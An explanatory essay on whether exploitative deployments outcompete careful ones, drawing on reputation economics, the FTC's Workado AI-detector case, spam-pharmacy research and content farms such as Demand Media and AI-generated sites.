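# Can exploitative AI deployments outcompete careful ones for long enough to matter?

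## What it means for exploitation to win, and for how long

Companies can often earn more now from AI products by imposing harms or risks on people who will notice them only later. A vendor can overstate what its software does, or a carmaker can put driverless cars on the road before finishing the safety work. Customers, platforms and regulators often react eventually, which ends the extra earnings. How much the delay matters depends on what happens in the meantime to the company, the people it harms and its more careful rivals. Economists have studied the same delay in markets for ordinary goods since the 1970s, and much of their work examines when the prospect of a reaction is enough to keep sellers honest.

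AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a chatbot wrote a passage, are a small, well-documented example. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), alleged that the Arizona company Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate from at least November 2022 until about 21 June 2024, some nineteen months. Students in Norway had built the detector's model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts and put their test results online. Workado took its figure from their results on academic prose, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday text. On such text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of machine-written passages. From September 2023 to August 2024, Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

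OpenAI released a detector too, in January 2023. It said from the start that the tool could confidently identify only 26% of AI-written text, according to Times Higher Education, in *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*. OpenAI withdrew the tool six months later, citing its low rate of accuracy in a notice on *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). Both detectors performed poorly, but the 26% and the 53.2% come from different tests and can't be used to rank them. OpenAI told users about its tool's weakness, while Workado was still advertising 98% for eleven months after OpenAI withdrew its detector.

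Did Workado win? That depends on what counts as winning, and the answer needs a few terms.

An *exploitative deployment* is a product or use of technology that raises present income by putting hidden or delayed costs on users, third parties or a shared resource. A *careful deployment* is a rival product whose maker gives up some present income or speed to avoid those costs. The difference is one of degree, and it depends on a company's conduct rather than how the company describes itself. OpenAI's conduct made it the careful party in the detector market, but it could be the exploitative party in another.

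The *window* is the time from the start of an exploitative strategy until it earns less than the careful alternative would. A *correction* is an event that closes the window, such as customers leaving, a platform penalty, a bank cutting off payments, an adverse court ruling or an agency withdrawing a licence. Some corrections come from a *gatekeeper*, an intermediary such as a search engine, bank or licensing body whose decision alone can end the exploiter's income. After a correction, the exploiter may attempt *re-entry*, restarting the same strategy under a new name, domain or account, as spammers do when they register new domains.

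Game theorists call the exploitative move *defecting*. The term comes from the prisoner's dilemma, which Friedman and Resnick (2001) set up with simple numbers in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both defect, both get 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating, so in a single round both defect and get nothing. Repetition changes the incentives, because a player who takes the extra point today may lose a point in every later round if the others defect in response. For a seller, cooperating means delivering the quality it promised, and defecting means charging for that quality and delivering less. The other player can be a customer, or a rival that shares something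 with the seller, such as an email system that works only while most senders limit their use of it.

### Why reputation should deter cheating

Buyers often cannot see the quality of what they are buying, and Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed that this alone can make a market collapse. Suppose used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. If both sides could see the quality, every car would be worth trading. If only the owners can see it, all cars must sell at the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5 and buyers will pay at most 0.75. At a price of 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, the average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay at most about 0.56. At any price, the cars on offer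 are worth less than that price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof applied the argument to dishonesty. Sellers who pass off bad goods as good ones lower the price buyers will pay any seller, so honest sellers leave the market. The cost of cheating therefore includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest trade that never happens. He also listed institutions that counteract this, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name lets buyers retaliate against a seller by not buying that brand again.

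Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, model how much a firm must stand to lose from customers' retaliation to stay honest. Their model has no courts, and its managers place no value on honesty. Buyers talk freely to one another, so if a firm cheats one customer, all of them know by the next period and none returns. Even so, if competition pushes the price down to the cost of making the good product, an honest firm earns nothing above its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave and will always cheat. Honesty requires a price premium, and the present value of the future premiums must exceed the gain from one round of cheating. In their formula, the profit from a round of cheating, divided by the profit from a round of honest trade, must stay below (1 + r)/r, where r is the interest rate per round. At 5%, a firm stays honest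 unless a single round of cheating brings in more than 21 times the honest profit.

Shapiro (1983), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the size of the premium, and the working version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, has the algebra. The price of a good product must equal its cost plus r, the interest rate per period, times the saving from making the worst product instead. Suppose the good version costs $10 to make, the worst version costs $6, and r is 10%. The price is then $10.40. A cheat who sells the $6 version at that price makes $4.40 once and nothing afterwards. An honest seller makes 40 cents now and in every later period, which is also worth $4.40 today. Honest sellers have to earn the premium, since a newcomer must sell the $10 product for $6 until buyers learn to trust it.

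Klein and Leffler point out that their model has the same form as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It also fails in the same way if everyone knows which round will be a firm's last. No premium can keep the firm honest in that round, so buyers will not pay for quality in it. The firm then has no future premium to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. An uncertain end date prevents this, but a firm that privately expects to close soon still has reason to cheat.

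### What the argument needs

Reputation deters exploitation only if buyers notice the harm soon. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, stressed that reputation works imperfectly at best because it can reward quality only after a lag. In the 1980 version of his premium model, the premium has to be about n times as large if buyers learn the true quality only after n periods, and about four times as large if they have a one-in-four chance of seeing it in any given period. Shapiro gave safety features as an example of something buyers can hardly judge even after purchase. Reputation still has some effect in such markets, though. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that high-quality firms end up with more customers because fewer of theirs leave dissatisfied. A user of Workado's detector was badly placed to judge its quality,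 because someone who does not know who wrote a text cannot tell that the detector's result is wrong.

Buyers may also notice harm and not mind it when it falls on somebody else. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* found that firms lost on average 38% of their market value when news of accounting fraud came out. It attributed two-thirds of that loss to reputation, over 7.5 times the part it attributed to legal penalties. The victims of accounting fraud are investors and others who deal with the firm, and they can change their terms. The victims of environmental violations are mostly neighbours and strangers. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated an earlier study of these violations, extended it to newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty in share prices on average. Share prices are an indirect measure, but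 the contrast is roughly what the theory would predict. It matters here because many exploitative deployments harm third parties or a shared resource and leave the paying customer content.

Buyers must also be able to trace the harm to its source. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers cannot tell one firm's goods from another's, every firm in the industry loses some future sales when one sells a bad product, and the firm that cheated bears only a fraction of the loss. And buyers must be free to leave. The model assumes they are, but an employee whose company chose the software may not be.

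The last requirement is that a cheat cannot easily come back under a new name. Klein and Leffler assume in a footnote that a firm whose customers have left cannot start again in the same industry. This assumption fails on the internet. Friedman and Resnick observed that eBay kept a user's feedback attached through any official change of name, but that a user could leave the feedback behind by registering again with a new email address.

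In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random and can see what each name has done before. If names are permanent, full cooperation can be sustained by a simple rule under which players treat newcomers well and defect against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. If players can change names freely, the rule fails, because a player can defect, take a new name and be treated well as a newcomer. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players sometimes defect against them until they have a record. This makes a new name worth less than an old one with a good history, but it also punishes honest newcomers. If a tenth of the players leave and a tenth arrive in each round, the community gets about 5% less than it would under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does significantly better in a large population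 where players occasionally make mistakes.

An entry fee serves the same purpose more directly, but a single fee rarely suits everyone. In their example, wealthy players value money at a hundredth of what poor players do. A fee that deters the wealthy from defecting and paying to re-enter has to be around 100 points, but a poor player can expect to gain only about 10 points over a lifetime in the game. They preferred a trusted intermediary that issues each person one irreplaceable pseudonym per community, without revealing who holds it.

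### How long a window has to be

The same reasoning gives a rule for how long an exploiter's window must be. Suppose a firm can run its product carefully and earn c a year forever, or run it exploitatively and earn e a year until a correction arrives, after which it earns nothing. Let r be the yearly discount rate, and let λ be the *exposure rate*, roughly the chance per year that a correction arrives. Because λ is a rate, it can exceed 1. If λ = 4, corrections arrive four times a year on average, and the expected window before one arrives, 1/λ, is three months.

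The careful income is worth c/r today. The exploitative income shrinks in value for two reasons, discounting and the growing chance that it has already stopped, so it is worth e/(r + λ). Exploitation pays when the second sum is larger than the first, which simplifies to

e/c > 1 + λ/r.

Klein and Leffler's condition applies when exposure takes exactly one round. At a discount rate of 10% a year, if exposure takes three months, exploitation is more profitable than care only if it earns 41 times the careful income until then. If exposure takes three years, it needs to earn about 4.3 times the careful income.

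Few firms with a decent honest business can multiply their income by 41. The ratio can still get that high if c is tiny, as it is for a seller without a good product. For example, a detector honestly advertised as catching 53% of machine-written text would presumably have sold few subscriptions at $49 a month. The three-month threshold also drops from 41 to 9 for an owner who discounts the future at 50% a year, perhaps because the money is about to run out.

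Now let the exploiter return after each correction, at a cost K for the new name, the new accounts and whatever else it has to replace. Corrections arrive λ times a year, so on average they cost λK a year, and the income never stops for good. The condition becomes

e > c + λK.

If K is a tenth of a year's careful income, a three-month window needs e to be only 1.4 times c.

| Expected window | Exposure rate λ | e/c needed, no re-entry | e/c needed, re-entry at K = c/10 |
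|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 41 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 3 years | 1/3 | 4.3 | 1.03 |
| 10 years | 1/10 | 2 | 1.01 |

The columns differ because the firm loses different amounts at each correction. In both formulas, exploiting wins only if the extra income from it, e − c, exceeds λ times that loss. The firm loses a business worth c/r, or ten years of careful income, if it cannot re-enter, and about five weeks of careful income if it can. Cutting the window from three years to three months therefore raises the threshold almost tenfold for a firm that cannot return, but only by about a third for one that can. Raising the cost of re-entry works better against the second kind of firm: if K rises to a full year's careful income, the three-month threshold goes from 1.4 to 5.

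### What the formulas leave out

These are crude models, and some of the simplifications matter a good deal.

The calculation assumes that incomes are constant. If both incomes would grow by 5% a year, the honest firm has more to lose, and the three-month threshold without re-entry roughly doubles, to 81. Klein and Leffler make the same point about growing firms, which need a smaller premium to stay honest. Holding the careful firm's income, c, constant also rules out any effect of the exploiter on its rivals. If exploiters take half of the careful firms' customers, c halves, and so does the income at which it becomes worthwhile for the next firm to exploit too. This is the same slide that Akerlof described, and models of AI races centre on a similar feedback.

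The first formula assumes that a firm earns nothing after exposure. But firms often stop the offending practice, apologise and keep most of their users. If the firm then earns nine-tenths of the careful income, the three-month threshold falls from 41 to 5. If it earns all of the careful income, any extra income from exploiting is a net gain. Fines raise the threshold, but by less than one might expect. A fine of one year's careful income, on top of the loss of the business, raises it from 41 to 45.

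In the second formula, the exploiter re-enters immediately. If it had to wait three months before each return, the three-month threshold would rise from 1.4 to about 2.4, mostly because the exploiter would earn nothing for half the time. The exposure rate also stays the same for every attempt, although a gatekeeper that has caught a scheme once will probably recognise it faster the second time.

### Long enough to matter

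A window of any length was long enough to matter if at least one of four things was true before the correction arrived.

1. *The exploiter profited.* It earned more than it would have earned by careful conduct, counting what the correction later cost it. High sales alone do not establish this. For Workado nobody outside the company can say, since the FTC's complaint contains no sales figures.

2. *Careful rivals suffered displacement.* They left the market, or copied the exploiter, before the correction. When the FTC announced its proposed settlement with Workado in April 2025, Chris Mufarrige, who headed its consumer-protection bureau, said that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers. That is a plausible mechanism, but he gave no measurement. OpenAI did leave the detector market while Workado stayed, but by its own account it left because its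 tool was inaccurate and not because a rival had taken its users.

3. *The exploiter kept its gains.* A *kept gain* is money, users or market position that it still holds after the correction. Here the Workado case is clear. The FTC's final order of August 2025 came fourteen months after the 98% claims had stopped. It requires the company to have evidence for future claims, to notify subscribers and to report on its compliance. It includes no payment, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

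4. *Harm became irreversible before the correction.* This can hold even if the exploiter lost money and every rival survived. The FTC's complaint mentions students whom a detector wrongly marks as cheats and journalists whose articles an editor rejects, though it does not count any. Workado had to email the people who had subscribed to its detector. It did not have to find the people whose writing they had run through it.

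## Email spam and the online pharmacies behind it

Email spammers flood a shared channel and leave mail providers and recipients to pay for the filtering. Between 2008 and 2012, researchers, many of them at the University of California, San Diego, infiltrated a spam network, bought goods from the shops it advertised and analysed the leaked accounts of three such businesses. Their figures cover income, costs and lifetimes, which are hard to get for most exploitative deployments.

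### One sale, from botnet to envelope

On 27 October 2010 the Grum botnet, a network of infected computers controlled remotely by criminals, sent an email headed "VIAGRA Official Site". Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the sale behind it in *Click Trajectories*. The recipient's mail server may refuse such a message because the sending computer is on a blacklist, and a filter may then move it to a junk folder if it looks suspicious. Recipients who saw this one could click on a picture of pills and prices. The link used a Russian domain registered nine days earlier, and a server in Brazil delivered the page, a shop called Pharmacy Express. At the checkout, a server in Turkey took the card details. The customer's bank then paid Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, where the shop had its merchant account, which a business needs to accept cards. Ten days later the pills arrived from a supplier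 in Chennai, India.

Several businesses shared the proceeds. Pharmacy Express was a brand of Mailien, a Russian *affiliate programme*. These programmes run the web shops, take the payments and arrange the shipping. Independent advertisers, called affiliates, bring in customers by spam or other means and usually keep 30–40% of each sale.

### What a million emails earned

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how often spam leads to a sale. They studied Storm, a botnet whose operators sent instructions through some infected machines to others that sent the mail. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which Storm began using as relays, and changed the links in the instructions that passed through them. The resulting spam led to the researchers' copy of the pharmacy's website, which returned an error at checkout so that nobody paid.

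Over 26 days in March and April 2008, these relays passed on instructions to send 347,590,389 pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The emails brought 10,522 visits to the shop, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. CCIED's project web page, *Spamalytics*, rounds this to one sale per 12.5 million emails.

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. If the affiliate kept half, as the researchers assumed, it earned $3.93 per million. Renting a botnet to deliver a million emails cost just under $80, so an affiliate who rented one would have lost about $76 per million and needed about 20 times as many sales to break even. The spam kept coming anyway, and the researchers suspected that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves. An owner pays no rental fee, so most of the $3.93 is left after paying perhaps two or three programmers. Storm as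 a whole probably sent about 23 billion of these emails in 26 days.

That last figure depends on an estimate that the relays saw 1.5% of Storm's activity. Kanich and colleagues scaled up the sales by the same factor and got about $3.5 million a year in pharmacy revenue, half of which would go to the affiliate. They rightly called the assumptions behind this estimate dangerous. Because it is based on only 28 sales, the true figure could be anywhere from about $2.3 million to $5 million through chance alone. The estimate also assumes that Storm sent pharmacy spam at the same rate all year and that every attempted purchase would have gone through.

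Records leaked later allow a partial check of this estimate. They began to circulate after the owners of two rival Russian programmes, GlavMed and RX-Promotion, fell out. McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed them in *PharmaLeaks*, along with the records of SpamIt, GlavMed's sister programme for email spammers. They were fairly confident that the data were genuine, partly because they found all their own earlier test orders in them. From June 2007 to April 2010, SpamIt paid Storm's operator only $169,000 for advertising its shops directly, less than a tenth of what the extrapolation gives for a single year. The operator may have earned more from other programmes or by renting out the botnet, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but it is a reason not to rely on it.

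### Short-lived domains and long-lived businesses

How long did the window last? A spammer's domain and a spammer's business give very different answers.

Blacklists could quickly make a domain useless, and affiliates then advertised a new one. The 45 programmes that Levchenko and colleagues followed used 69,002 domains in three months. Some domains lasted much longer, including the one in the Pharmacy Express email, which still worked when the researchers wrote their paper. But a domain did not need to last, because most visitors in the Storm experiment arrived within a day of the email, although a tenth took between a week and a month.

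In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy and colleagues report that all three programmes, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, had been running for at least five years. GlavMed took in $81 million from January 2007 to April 2010, and SpamIt took in $92 million in nearly the same period. RX-Promotion took in $12 million in just over a year.

The leaked accounts also show that GlavMed and SpamIt spent $511,000 on replacement domains in the twelve months to April 2010, about 0.8% of revenue. When the correction is domain blocking, this spending is the λK term in the re-entry formula, e > c + λK. Faster blocking would have raised the cost, but even five times as much would have been only about 4% of revenue.

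### Why customers did not stop it

Almost none of the people annoyed by spam bought from it, so they had no business to take elsewhere. Some tried to retaliate by placing fake orders, but SpamIt's operators filtered out customer names that contained "spam" or swear words.

Buyers mostly got what they had ordered. Levchenko and colleagues received 49 of the 56 purchases for which their card was charged, and at least two of the others arrived too late for the mailbox the researchers had rented. GlavMed's median price for ten tablets of generic Viagra was $42.57 before shipping, compared with $193.99 for the branded drug from a legitimate retailer. Repeat orders brought in 27% of GlavMed's revenue and 38% of SpamIt's.

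Reputation therefore had some effect, as Klein and Leffler's model would predict, because a shop that hoped for repeat orders had a reason to send the pills. It could still keep spamming. The programmes also didn't depend on loyal customers, since GlavMed and SpamIt each gained about 3,500 new customers a week and showed no sign of running out of them.

### Three banks

A shop that wanted Western customers had to accept Visa or Mastercard, and few banks would knowingly take it on. Levchenko and colleagues made 76 purchases that a bank authorised, and just 13 banks handled them all. They matched each programme's bank to the amount of spam advertising that programme. Three banks served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam, and Azerigazbank alone served those behind over 60%. These are shares of spam, not of money. To calculate them, the researchers assumed that each programme used the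 same bank for all its shops, which the test purchases largely confirmed.

Banks were also much harder to replace than domains. A new domain could cost less than a dollar, while a new merchant account took days or weeks to set up. Banks that accepted such risky clients commonly held back 10% of each client's revenue for up to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and a shop that lost its account could lose that money too.

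RX-Promotion sold oxycodone and other controlled drugs, which made up 48% of its revenue while it could take card payments for them. On 10 May 2010, after a complaint from Visa, an Icelandic bank closed the accounts that handled those sales. The programme needed twelve weeks to arrange replacements in Azerbaijan, and in at least one month it made a loss. By September it was keeping over 30% of its revenue as profit, its best month in the financial records. A programme could therefore recover even from losing its bank, though this was far more expensive than losing a domain.

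### What happened when brand owners complained

From late 2011, brand owners systematically targeted the merchant accounts. A company would buy a counterfeit of its own product, see from the card transaction which bank had received the money, and complain to the card network. The network then told the bank to act or face fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) draws on test purchases from 40 programmes and data on about 170 of these complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days.

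The programmes were harder to get rid of. The researchers looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use:

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
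| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints forced pharmacies to change banks but did not make pharmacy programmes more likely to stop selling. Sellers of pirated software were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint. These comparisons are rough because the groups are small and brand owners chose their targets, but other evidence from the software trade supports the software result.

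Savage (2013), a member of the research group, dates the start of Microsoft's complaints against these sellers to November 2011. That month one programme told its affiliates that its accounts had suddenly been frozen, and another closed while it looked for a new bank. On 23 January 2012 a leading affiliate wrote that the sun was setting on the business. A week later, *Priceless* reports, a forum post announced that all the programmes had closed. The programmes had been selling openly through the same few banks, and nearly all of them were gone about ten weeks after the first accounts were frozen. Two kept their banks by dropping Microsoft's products and selling other firms' software.

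McCoy and colleagues think software sellers fared much worse than pharmacies because the manufacturer went after every programme and every new account, so no bank had reason to expect a lasting client. The pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and the complaints against them were less consistent. Some pharmacies adapted by telephoning new customers to catch investigators, or by asking for photo ID, though one affiliate said that only about 10% of his orders then went through. Others disguised drug sales as groceries or cosmetics in the card system. The share of pharmacy payments with a false category rose from around 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. One affiliate complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm", but most of the pharmacies were still selling.

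Payment firms willing to take such clients also adapted. A 2016 talk abstract from USENIX, a computing association, describes "bullet-proof" card processing that had become essential to shops selling counterfeit electronics and luxury goods. The payment system remained the weak point, but exploiting it took continuing effort.

### Who gained and who paid

The RX-Promotion programme made $1.3 million in profit on $7.8 million in revenue over seven months of 2010, according to its accounts. GlavMed and SpamIt had a margin of 10–20%, according to chat logs, or roughly $17–35 million on their combined revenue of $173 million. The median GlavMed affiliate earned only $292 a year, while the most successful affiliate in the records earned $4.6 million, from web advertising rather than email. Virus Bulletin's *Investigating the abuse of search engines to promote illicit online pharmacies* (2011)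 concluded that web search probably brought in most illegal pharmacy sales.

There is little sign that spam-advertised pharmacies displaced legitimate sellers. Licensed pharmacies presumably lost some sales to these much cheaper rivals, but none of these studies measured how many, and few legitimate merchants copied the spammers' methods. Mail providers and their users kept using email and paid for defences against spam. Kanich and colleagues describe a multi-billion-dollar anti-spam industry, whereas GlavMed and SpamIt together took in $67.7 million in their best year. The harm to email was probably many times what the spammers gained.

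The exploiters kept nearly all of what they had made before a correction came. Holding back 10% of revenue for 180 days puts about 5% of a year's revenue at risk, and fines took 1.4% of RX-Promotion's revenue. Complaints cut off future income but did not lead to past commissions being taken back.

Some of the harm was probably irreversible too. RX-Promotion filled about 8,000 orders for opiates. The records do not show what happened to the buyers, but if any became addicted, closing a merchant account would not have reversed it.

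### What language models change

A language model can write a different, fluent email to every recipient, but this saves bulk spammers little money. Storm already used templates that automatically varied the wording to confuse filters, so writing cost almost nothing per email. If a model wrote each email individually for a hundredth of a cent, a million emails would cost $100 to write and $80 to send through a rented botnet. At about $49 in commission per sale, the affiliate would need 3.7 sales per million emails to break even, 46 times Storm's rate.

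An improvement of that size is conceivable, because filters stopped nearly all spam in 2008. Only about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' Gmail test accounts reached the inbox. But better wording helps only against filters that judge wording, not against blacklists of sending computers. Most mail domains accepted less spam from a computer once it was blacklisted.

Frauds that need a conversation have different economics because their main cost is the time someone spends answering replies. Suppose one reply in 500 eventually leads to a payment of $1,000, making the average reply worth $2. A scammer who pays someone $5 an hour to spend an hour on each reply loses an average of $3 per reply. If a model handles each conversation for 10 cents, the scammer makes an average of $1.90. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a model could matter most, by making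 it profitable to target people whom a human scammer would have ignored.

Such frauds may also escape the control that worked best against spam, which was closing the sellers' merchant accounts. The pirated-software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin after losing their card accounts failed, because shoppers who can't pay by card can shop elsewhere. But someone who believes they are helping a relative or making an investment may pay however the fraudster asks. If they pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, Visa has no merchant account to close.

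## Content farms, before and after AI writing tools

A content farm publishes large numbers of cheap articles on whatever people type into search engines, and earns money from the advertisements beside them. Like email spam, the articles fill a shared channel, in this case search results, and leave other people to sort the useful from the useless. The harm to any one reader is small, perhaps a wasted minute. Many farms depend on Google for both their readers and their advertisements. Google has acted against content farms several times since 2011, first when people wrote the articles and later when language models did.

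### Articles at $10 to $20 apiece

The founders of Demand Media started the company in 2006 on the idea that they could calculate the return on an article before paying for it. Its software estimated how much advertising revenue an article on a topic like planting tomatoes would bring in over several years, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*. More than 7,000 writers then produced 5,000 articles and videos a day for $10 to $20 apiece. The company's best-known site, eHow, held hundreds of thousands of short how-to articles.

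Some of Demand Media's articles were useful. Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media, its writers not so much* (2011) contrasted the company's helpful advice on wedding showers with an article on how to put on a Speedo. eHow also carried several articles on the same question, such as how to recognise a fake Rolex. Demand Media was a mild case of exploitative deployment, because it filled search results with pages that existed mainly because they would rank but didn't cheat its readers.

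Demand Media's shares began trading on 26 January 2011. Investors had bought them at $17, and they closed that day at $22.65. At that price the company was worth nearly $1.9 billion, more than the New York Times Company at $1.56 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media shares jump 33% in trading debut* (2011). Demand Media had lost money in each of the previous two years. A month before the shares began trading, Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) had pointed out that the chief executive, Richard Rosenblatt, repeatedly called the company profitable when its filing showed otherwise. Fortune also warned that Google might demote the company's articles.

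### Google's Panda update

Google did so within months. On 24 February 2011, in *Finding more high-quality sites in search*, Google announced a ranking change to push down sites that added little value or copied from others. The change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries and became known as Panda, after the Google engineer Navneet Panda.

At first, eHow seemed unaffected by Panda. Its US audience peaked in March, at 70.5 million visitors, according to comScore figures in the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. Demand Media's shares reached their highest closing price, $24.57, the same month. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to all its English-language users and to more of the "long tail" of low-quality sites. This second round affected only about 2% of US queries, but probably many of those that led to eHow. Demand Media's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for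 2011 dates the decline in eHow's traffic to the second quarter.

Demand Media's audience fell from 75.5 million visitors in January 2011 to just under 57 million in July, and its shares fell to $5.62 by October. The company halved its spending on cheap how-to articles, removed thousands of duplicates and began requiring writers to know their subjects. Its audience rose to 61.3 million by January 2012. But by September 2013, eHow's US audience had fallen to 46.3 million, about a third below its peak. Rosenblatt, the chief executive, resigned the next month, and the shares closed at $5.34 on the next trading day. TheDomains' *Demand Media Shares Hit 52 Week Low After Rosenblatt Resigns* (2013) put the company's value at $466 million.

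The window had lasted about five years from the company's founding. But Demand Media's business suffered less than its share price did. Revenue from its websites and other media rose from $153 million in 2010 to $246 million in 2012 before it stopped growing. Two of its other sites, Livestrong and Cracked, had doubled their traffic in a year, and the company had bought several businesses. Search engines supplied only 39% of its page views in 2011. It relied more on Google for money after Panda, as advertising and content deals with Google rose from 29% of its revenue in 2010 to 33% in 2011.

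### Who sold before the fall

Some of the early shareholders sold shares in the IPO. They had planned to sell 3 million but raised that to 4.4 million at the last minute, CNNMoney reported in *Demand Media shares soar 33% in IPO* (2011). By the time the offering closed, they had sold 5.06 million, according to Demand Media (2011). They received about $86 million before fees, at $17 a share, for stock that would have been worth $27 million at the October 2013 price.

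Demand Media's announcement did not name the sellers, but its later filings show that the largest backers kept most of their shares. Oak Investment Partners held 22.4 million shares, or 27% of the company, in April 2011. It still held all of them in February 2012, after most of the fall in the share price. Spectrum Equity and a Goldman Sachs fund held as many shares in April 2013 as they had two years earlier. Oak's stake was worth about $508 million at the close of the first day's trading, and would have been worth $120 million at the October 2013 price.

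Others did reduce their holdings between the two lists. Rosenblatt's fell from 4.0 million shares to 3.5 million, and those of another executive, Charles Hilliard, fell from about 745,000 to 18,000. The lists give no dates or prices, so any sales may have come near the share price's peak or long after it. Two directors, Peter Guber and Robert Bennett, each bought about $1 million of shares at $17 in the flotation, so they probably did not expect Google to cut the company's traffic within three months.

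### What a $2 article changes

Language models have made articles much cheaper to produce. In early 2026 DoubleVerify, a firm that checks where online advertisements appear, found more than 200 websites run by a single group. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that the operators had left their instructions to the AI model exposed in the sites' code. Mediaweek's *Inside AutoBait* (2026) estimates that an article could cost less than $2.25 to generate, and each one could create hundreds of chances to show an advertisement.

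A cheaper article also needs less time to earn back its cost. Suppose each article earns $5 a year. One that cost $15 takes three years to pay for itself, while one that cost $2.25 takes less than six months. To make the cheaper article lose money, Google has to find and demote it almost seven times as fast.

In a well-known early case, the marketer Jake Ward used AI to publish about 1,800 articles for a company called Causal, covering the same topics as the pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials. In late 2023 he described this as an "SEO heist" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the work of getting pages to rank well) and claimed 3.6 million visits. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* that Causal's traffic then fell from about 610,000 visits at the start of October to 190,000 by the middle of December.

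At the time, Google's rule targeted automatically generated text, but it had become hard to enforce because models could produce fluent text and a little human editing could disguise the output. On 5 March 2024 Google introduced a policy against *scaled content abuse*, which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. The policy applies equally to pages produced by people, software or both, and Google has never specified how many pages count as too many.

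Google's automated system, SpamBrain, can demote a site without notice. Human reviewers can also penalise a site, but the owner then gets a written notice and can appeal. As Rijo explains, Google's rules for publishers also forbid Google-served ads on pages that break its spam policies, and since December 2024 Google has refused to run ads that lead to sites its reviewers have removed from search results. A farm that relies on Google for readers, income and promotion can therefore lose all three at once.

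### How long AI-written pages keep their readers

In *It Works Until It Doesn't*, Lily Ray (2026) followed more than 220 websites that had been publicly named as customers of AI writing tools, mostly in success stories on the vendors' own pages. By May 2026, 54% had lost at least 30% of their peak search traffic, 39% at least half, and 22% at least three-quarters. Typically, a site added pages rapidly for six to twelve months, its traffic peaked three to six months later, and most of the gain disappeared within another year, so the whole cycle lasted roughly one to two and a half years.

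These percentages probably overstate how much Google punished AI writing. Ray measured each site's decline from its peak, and vendors write success stories about customers who are doing well, so some decline was to be expected. She had no comparison group of similar sites that didn't use the tools, and ordinary sites may also have lost readers over the same period, such as to the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results. Many companies had themselves removed or redirected the pages. The traffic figures are estimates from two commercial services, and Ray makes her living helping companies recover from Google's changes. She describes her finding as a correlation. Of the sites she measured, 46% had lost less than 30% of their peak traffic, if any.

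Ray's best evidence that Google was responsible is the timing. At least 40 sites began to decline around 20 January 2026 and had lost between 40% and 95% of their search traffic by April. Many had published dozens or even thousands of "best of" lists that put their own company first. So many separate businesses are unlikely to have started losing traffic in the same week by coincidence, although Google never confirmed an update. Ray also found that the sites still growing had mostly avoided such formulaic pages, but she gives no numbers for those sites.

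SE Ranking, which sells SEO software, ran an experiment that its marketing chief, Bogdan Babiak, described in Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search*. The company bought 20 new domains in late 2024, put 100 unedited AI-written articles on each and left them alone. Google indexed 71% of the 2,000 articles within 36 days. Babiak reports that 28% were in the top 100 results for some search, but only 3% were about three months after publication.

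The actual fall may have been smaller, because Babiak gives the 28% as a share of "ranking URLs" and the 3% as a share of pages. If the 28% refers only to the 1,419 articles that Google had indexed, it amounts to 20% of the 2,000. There was also no control group of human-written articles. The domains were new, no other sites linked to them, and Babiak says that early visibility is typical for a new site while Google tests its pages. Careful articles on the same 20 domains might have fallen in the rankings just as quickly.

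Some of the sites later gained visibility, which suggests that detection was not a smooth process. During a Google spam update in August 2025, ten of the 20 sites became more visible for about two weeks, and the share of pages ranking in the top 100 rose to 20%. Six of the ten soon fell back, but four kept a slight improvement. In March 2026 the company running the sites added new AI articles to eight of them. Within days, the older articles were appearing in search more often, and those on the business site appeared 17 times as often as in the previous month.

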